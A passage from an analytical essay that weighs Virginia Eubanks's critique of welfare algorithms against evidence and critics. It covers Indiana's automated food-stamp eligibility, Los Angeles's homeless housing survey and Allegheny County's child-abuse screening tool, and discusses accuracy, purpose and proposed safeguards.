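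Automation also pushed out needier people at renewal. People who left food stamps in the automated counties had incomes 7.9 percent lower than those who left elsewhere and were 5.1 percent more likely to be disabled. But at the first application, the people who failed to get in tended to be better off. Wu and Meyer think some of these applicants were ineligible, because Indiana's food stamp overpayments fell sharply compared with the national rate after 2008. Governor Daniels could claim this as a success, but the increase in wrongful exclusions fell mostly on needier people, so automation was a poor way to catch fraud.

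Losing benefits also hurt people's finances. Bhardwaj and Tabak, in *Effect of Redetermination of Safety-net on Financial Distress and Local Crime*, used the same staggered rollout with consumer credit records and found that automation led to more bankruptcy filings, more and larger debts in collections, and lower credit scores.

This is the material harm that Davis did not think the case studies could establish. His other judgement, that the failure was organisational, is better supported. Wu and Meyer measured the modernisation as a whole, which combined the software, the call centres, the loss of personal caseworkers and the stricter treatment of mistakes. They attribute the losses to too little personal help, less tolerance for errors, and delays and technical faults at the call centres. They cannot say how much each contributed, though they think mechanised processing made the system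 less forgiving. Food stamp enrolment began to recover around the time the state and IBM revised their contract, before the state ended it, so some of the damage may have been repairable without giving up automation.

Jon Lebkowsky made an argument like Davis's in the WELL discussion. He had worked in Texas welfare offices in the 1980s and 1990s with software that calculated eligibility but let caseworkers use their judgement. In his experience, it worked well, and he blamed mismanagement for what happened in Indiana. Eubanks replied that "technology IS people", because people design it and build their values into it. Eubanks, who also works as a brick mason, compared software to her six trowels, each with a shape that suits one job and makes it bad at others. This explains why she would not accept Davis's division between the computer and the organisation. But an official who has to repair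 such a system still needs to know whether to rewrite the software or bring back the caseworkers.

Texas also shows why one state's experience is hard to generalise. In 2005, years after Lebkowsky had left, the state hired the consulting firm Accenture to computerise eligibility decisions for children's health insurance. According to Wu and Meyer, it cancelled the contract in 2007, after a trial in two counties had wrongly ended thousands of cases. They see similarities to Indiana both there and in Britain's introduction of Universal Credit, which combined several benefits into one. Indiana was therefore not an isolated case. But by 2016 every American state let people apply for food stamps online, through a call centre or by telephone interview, up from ten in 2002, and a handful of known failures cannot show how often such changes go wrong.

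### What the Los Angeles survey asks in return

Davis and Eubanks agree that the coordinated entry system in Los Angeles is an improvement on the disorder before it. This supports her critics, who ask for exactly this comparison. She objects to what homeless people must give up to take part. In the WELL discussion she describes a survey that asks whether they are trading sex for drugs and whether there is a warrant for their arrest. Federal rules allow agencies to share some of the information with the police on a spoken request alone. She writes that people feel they have to incriminate themselves for "a slightly better lottery ticket for housing".

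Davis accepts most of this. He observes that few people will pass up a chance of housing to protect their privacy. Whether the exchange is fair depends on how many applicants get a home they would not have got under the old arrangement, and on how often the police ask for the files. Neither Davis's review nor Eubanks's account in the WELL discussion gives those figures. Davis hoped that two ballot measures Los Angeles had recently passed to fund housing and services would ease the shortage. Applicants would then face the same intrusive questions but at least have a better chance of getting a home.

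## Her reply that purpose matters more than accuracy

With enough homes, Los Angeles would have no reason to rank homeless people, and Eubanks's main reply to her critics starts from that thought. She thinks it is the wrong question to ask whether an algorithm sorts poor people better than a caseworker did. She has made the argument piecemeal, in an article and in many interviews. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

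1. A system that sorts people for help takes for granted that some of them will go without a basic need such as housing. Accepting this is a political choice.
2. A more accurate system leaves that choice in place.
3. It also makes the choice look technical, because people argue about who should score highest and forget to ask why there is so little to share.
4. Comparing error rates therefore cannot settle whether the system is just.

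In Scientific American, Eubanks complains that the field has at best been "incrementally improving the accuracy and fairness of systems with questionable social benefit". She put it more bluntly to Adler-Bell, comparing the tools to a sophisticated way of sharing out a bad pie and saying, "I want a different pie."

Eubanks uses the term "empathy overrides" for systems that take over decisions people find too hard to make themselves. The press list on her website quotes her telling The Atlantic that these systems provide the emotional distance needed to make "what are inhuman decisions". In UVA Data Points' *A Conversation with Virginia Eubanks* (2023), a podcast recorded in 2019, she said that technology isn't necessarily dangerous in itself, but that in public services it is "politics, pretending it's not politics". She does not explicitly state the conclusion about error rates, but without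 it her argument does not answer Miller's demand for a human baseline.

"Purpose" here means the job a system does in welfare policy, whatever its designers intended. On the WELL, Eubanks told Davidow and colleagues that intent is "much less important than impact". She compared a neutral tool to a car without gears on the hills of San Francisco. A tool that takes no account of existing inequality, she argued, will make it worse, however kind the person who built it. In EdSurge's *Why One Professor Says We Are Automating Inequality* (2018), she grants that the new technologies have "great potential" to lower barriers and speed up results, and blames punitive social assistance for the systems agencies build instead.

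Eubanks would replace "moral thermometers", which measure whether a person deserves help, with "universal floors", such as fully funded public programmes and guaranteed good pay. She cites the sociologists Mark Rank and Thomas Hirschl, who found that 51 percent of Americans spend some time below the poverty line between the ages of 20 and 64. *The Unfeeling State* (Fourcade, 2019), a sympathetic review of the book, explains that if everyone gets a benefit, there is no need to sort people. Fourcade adds that Eubanks cautiously endorses a universal basic income but does not discuss the taxes needed to pay for it.

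The claim that ranking hides the political choice is the least well supported part of the argument. Eubanks offers no evidence that voters or officials who see a ranking become less willing to pay for housing, and Los Angeles passed its two ballot measures when the coordinated entry system was already running. According to the same press list, she also told Gizmodo something close to the opposite, that the tools make inequalities "so visible" that they offer a chance to attack the roots of the problem.

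The rest of the argument fits some of the three systems better than others. Los Angeles divides a limited supply of homes. Indiana had to decide whether each applicant met the rules, and giving food stamps to one family did not leave less for another. In Allegheny County, investigators' time is scarce, but many of the families do not want to be investigated.

### Two questions for designers

Eubanks has a test for people who build such systems, which she calls a Hippocratic oath and admits is "a little bit silly". Designers should ask whether the system increases the self-determination of poor and working people, and whether anyone would tolerate it if it were aimed at other people. If either answer is no, she told Adler-Bell, they should not build it. By self-determination she means people's power to make the most consequential decisions in their own lives, such as how to raise their children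 and where to live.

Indiana's system fails the first question, since it cut off eligible people and took away the caseworkers who had helped them. The second question is harder to answer than it seems, because people with good jobs also run into systems like this, although they have more money and know-how to fight them. Fourcade retells the story that opens the book, in which Eubanks's health insurer investigated her family for fraud after her partner was attacked in the street. Eubanks suspected that an algorithm had flagged them, and restoring their benefits took a year.

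In Los Angeles, people who get a home through the coordinated entry system gain much more control over their lives, but those who answer the survey and get nothing have only given away information. Whether self-determination increases overall depends on how many people are in each group and what would have happened to them under the old system. Eubanks's second question, whether people would tolerate the tool if it were aimed at those who aren't poor, has no single answer either. Americans of every income accept a ranked waiting list for organ transplants, so ranking by need can be tolerable. They would be less likely to accept a housing application that asked about trading sex for drugs and let police obtain the answers.

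The AFST raises the problem of whose self-determination counts. An unnecessary investigation takes control away from parents, but an abused child has very little control to begin with, and both may be poor. Eubanks has a strong case on the second question. Middle-class parents would surely object if a county fed their private therapy records into a risk score. But they would object just as much if a call screener read those records, and screeners in Allegheny County were looking up families' histories before the AFST existed. The older practice therefore fails the test along with the tool.

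Eubanks's own example of a good tool is mRelief, a Chicago organisation that helps people apply for food stamps. She told the Virginia podcast that New York's online form has about 20 screens of intrusive questions and sends all the answers to the state before applicants know whether they qualify. mRelief keeps the answers anonymous, checks whether the person is likely to be eligible and only then asks permission to release the answers. This passes both questions easily, but it would stop passing if the eligibility check were often wrong, because people who qualified would give up.

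The test also requires a baseline, because nobody can say whether a system increases self-determination without knowing what people could do before. To that extent, answering Eubanks's first question takes the same kind of evidence Miller asks for, but with a different measure of success.

In *A Hippocratic Oath for Data Science*, Eubanks (2018) published a longer version of the oath, in which designers promise, among other things, that informed consent will always prevail over convenience. This seems to rule out the AFST, which runs without families' consent. *Oaths and the Ethics of Automated Data* discusses such proposals in general and objects that an oath is an individual solution to systemic problems. Eubanks ought to have some sympathy with this objection, since an oath relies on designers' good intentions and she wrote on the WELL that protections should work without "good intentions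 by individual designers or policy-makers".

### What would satisfy her?

In her review in Issues in Science and Technology, Stephanie Wykstra asks whether Allegheny County's AFST could ever meet a burden of proof that it was fairer and more accurate than human judgement alone. She also asks whether there are changes Eubanks would want to see, or whether any algorithm is a bad idea there. She finds no clear answer in Eubanks's chapter on the county. Wykstra also complains that the book spends little time separating the harm technology does from the harm people do. Her charitable explanation is that Eubanks is "very likely" making a different point, that technology does little for people in need while policy stays stingy and punitive.

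That reading fits Los Angeles but is too mild for Allegheny County. Wykstra herself notes that Eubanks called the system there "one of the most dangerous things I've ever seen", which is a stronger charge than failing to help enough. Eubanks comes closest to answering Wykstra's question about algorithms in Scientific American, where she says child well-being is "innately subjective, making it a poor candidate for predictive modeling". If she means this strictly, no screening model would satisfy her. But some of what matters to a child's well-being is fairly objective, including the hospital visits for injuries that the Colorado trial counted.

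Fourcade also asks whether the real problem is automation or the way Americans treat the poor, and decides that it is "very much a political problem". Evidence from Indiana now partly answers that question. Wu and Meyer found that the automated counties lost more recipients than the counties that kept their caseworkers, although both had the same governor and benefit programmes. Stingy state policy therefore cannot by itself explain the difference. The modernisation caused the additional losses, though the software was only one part of the modernisation.

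The case for accuracy was made before the book came out. Allegheny County asked two ethicists, Tim Dare from Auckland and Eileen Gambrill from Berkeley, to review the AFST before its launch, and its Department of Human Services published their analysis in 2017. They argue that ethical questions about such tools are "unavoidably comparative", because staff will make these decisions with or without a model. A less accurate method stigmatises more families who have done nothing wrong and misses more children who need protection. Dare and Gambrill conclude that declining to use the most accurate measure of risk raises serious ethical problems of its own. The county quoted this conclusion with approval in its response.

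Dare and Gambrill assume too readily that the model is the most accurate option. They wrote that predictive models are more accurate than any alternative, including very good professionals, before anyone had used the AFST on a live call, and later evaluations found more modest gains. They also call models more transparent than people. Eubanks rejects this in a passage of her book, reproduced in Carrigan's *Humans as blackboxes, machines as transparent* (2019), where she calls the idea of people as unknowable black boxes "deeply troubling". In Dare and Gambrill's favor, the county's data showed that screeners were more inclined to screen in Black children than white children when no home visit was required, and more inclined to screen them out when one was. Nobody could have seen this pattern by watching one screener at work. However, the same finding suggests that a visit may reduce bias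 without any score.

Dare and Gambrill also think purpose matters. They compare the AFST with predictive policing, where officers relying on biased records stop young Black men who were stopped before. They think this objection doesn't apply to the AFST because a high score leads to a closer look and an offer of help, but they approve of the tool only if there are effective, supportive services and adequate money. They ask what good it does to diagnose more asthma if nobody treats it effectively.

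Eubanks disputes that condition. She told Adler-Bell that some parents feel they have to give up their children to get the resources they need to care for them, and that three-quarters of investigations concern neglect, which is hard to tell apart from poverty. If investigations mostly punish, then by Dare and Gambrill's own reasoning the AFST is much closer to stop and search. The Colorado trial is some evidence for their side, since children had fewer injuries when staff could see the scores and investigated the same share of families. But injury counts don't measure what an investigation does to a family that did nothing wrong.

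Erin Dalton, who was deputy director of the county's human services department by 2019, defends the tool on practical grounds. In MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports*, she describes referrals surging faster than the county can add staff. During one influx of truancy cases, workers may have treated the reports as a group instead of studying each one. "Government and life is about incremental improvement," she said. Eubanks had already told the county that it need not wait for the end of poverty to improve its services, so the two disagree less than it seems. They differ on whether small improvements to triage make larger reforms less likely, and neither has evidence on that.

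### Where accuracy still counts

Suppose Los Angeles has ten homes for twenty people. A perfect ranking and a lottery would both leave ten people on the street, and only more homes would change that. Eubanks is right in this case that greater accuracy wouldn't solve the main problem, but it may still matter a great deal to the people waiting. If five of the twenty would probably die without a home, a lottery would house two or three of them on average, while a perfect ranking would house all five.

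Child protection is different, because better screening can reduce both kinds of mistake. Suppose callers report 100 children, ten of them are in danger, and staff have time for 40 investigations. If staff find six of the ten, they miss four and investigate 34 families needlessly. If a better method helps them find eight, they miss two and investigate 32 families needlessly. Four families are better off, even without more housing or higher wages.

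Eubanks has reason to care about both children who need protection and families who are wrongly investigated. She told Adler-Bell that the state has a responsibility to step in to protect children, while acknowledging that not everybody agrees with her. When she wrote to the county about an "unacceptably high rate of error", she was rightly treating wrongful investigations as an injustice. Her objection that the AFST predicts foster placement rather than harm is also about accuracy.

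Accuracy was the main issue in Indiana. A wrongful denial took food or medical care from someone legally entitled to it and gave nothing to anyone else in need. Eubanks criticized the IBM contract for leaving the accuracy of decisions out of its key measures. Her argument that purpose matters more than accuracy is therefore strongest in Los Angeles, where there is not enough help for everyone who needs it. It adds least in Indiana, where a system that correctly gave benefits to everyone eligible would have met most of her complaints.

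### When two designs are equally accurate

In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit that applies statistics to human rights work, examined the AFST's design. Their paper, *The Devil is in the Details*, treats the designers' technical choices as policy choices. The same family can get different labels depending on how the designers built the tool, according to the ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families*.

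One such choice is to show screeners only the highest score in a household. Households with more children are more likely to have one who scores high. If each child independently had a 10 percent chance of a high score, a household with four children would have a 34 percent chance of at least one. Siblings share many records, so the real effect is smaller. Using referrals from 2010 to 2014, the researchers calculated that the county's method would have labelled about 33 percent of referred Black households "high risk", compared with 20 percent of other referred households.

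Another choice is to count whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail, for any reason, or has used the county's behavioural health programme. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* objects that these facts, which families cannot change, cast "permanent suspicion" on them and can count against parents with disabilities. The researchers found that other designs could have been less discriminatory without meaningfully reducing accuracy, even as the developers defined it.

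The 33 and 20 percent are modelled figures for labels, which supervisors can override. They do not show that the AFST treated Black families worse than staff had before, and the studies of actual screening decisions suggest the opposite. The analysis does show that the county cannot always choose between designs on accuracy alone. Dare and Gambrill could hardly imagine an ethical case against choosing whichever instrument predicts best. But if two instruments are about equally accurate and one flags Black families less often, the county needs a reason other than accuracy for its choice.

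The ACLU says it asked the county and the designers to comment on the paper and got no response. In its 2017 reply to Dare and Gambrill, the county had acknowledged racial disparities in its data and asked people to judge the AFST against existing practice. That is a fair answer to someone who wants to return to the old system, but it doesn't answer the ACLU, which compares the AFST with a better version of the tool.

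This is good evidence for Eubanks's view that designers make political decisions. It also means designers can do more than she sometimes allows, because they could reduce a racial gap by changing how the screen displays a score, even if poverty stayed the same.

### Ending poverty, and what to do meanwhile

When readers ask Eubanks for a plan to build better technology, she tells them to "join in social movements, and end poverty everywhere, and forever". She admitted to Adler-Bell that this is frustrating, but called it "the real answer". She gave data science students a similar reply in 2019, saying she wished she had a five-point plan for them.

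Eubanks was still making this argument in February 2022, when El País Semanal ran an interview under the headline of her remark that technology gives us an excuse not to face social problems. Her next book, *A Guide to Open Water Lifesaving* (2026), is about trauma survivors. Neither the press list nor the biography on her website indicates that she has changed her mind about welfare algorithms.

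Ending poverty would not help a supervisor who has to decide on a referral tonight. For the meantime, Eubanks proposed four safeguards in Scientific American. They partly answer Wykstra's question about what Eubanks would change. An agency could adopt all four and still use an algorithm.

She would first test whether the predictions bring about their own outcomes. For example, parents who fear a high score might avoid public services, and the resulting stress might lead to abuse or neglect. The county could check whether families used its addiction and mental health services less after learning of the AFST. The existing evaluations could not have detected this effect because they start from a call to the hotline.

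She also wants agencies to be able to halt a system that does harm. In the Virginia podcast, she recalls asking the AFST's designers what they would do if a future administration scored every family in the county and used the scores to remove children. They said they would try to secure a contractual right to speak out. Eubanks wanted something stronger, a "kill switch" that would stop the tool from working.

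Her demand that agencies collect data without coercion is harder to meet. Dare and Gambrill acknowledge that people may have no real choice about handing over information if essential services require it. They accept the AFST's use of such records partly because someone has already called with a concern, and partly because a diligent screener could have looked up the same records. The county went further and said it did not consider consent a relevant concern. Neither answer helps a mother who is deciding whether to seek addiction treatment and knows the county will keep the record.

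Finally, she asks for clear ways to remedy the harm a system causes. This safeguard depends most on accuracy, since a family has to be able to show that the system got something wrong. But according to the ACLU, many families don't know that the county uses the AFST, and those it investigates cannot find out how the tool scored them.
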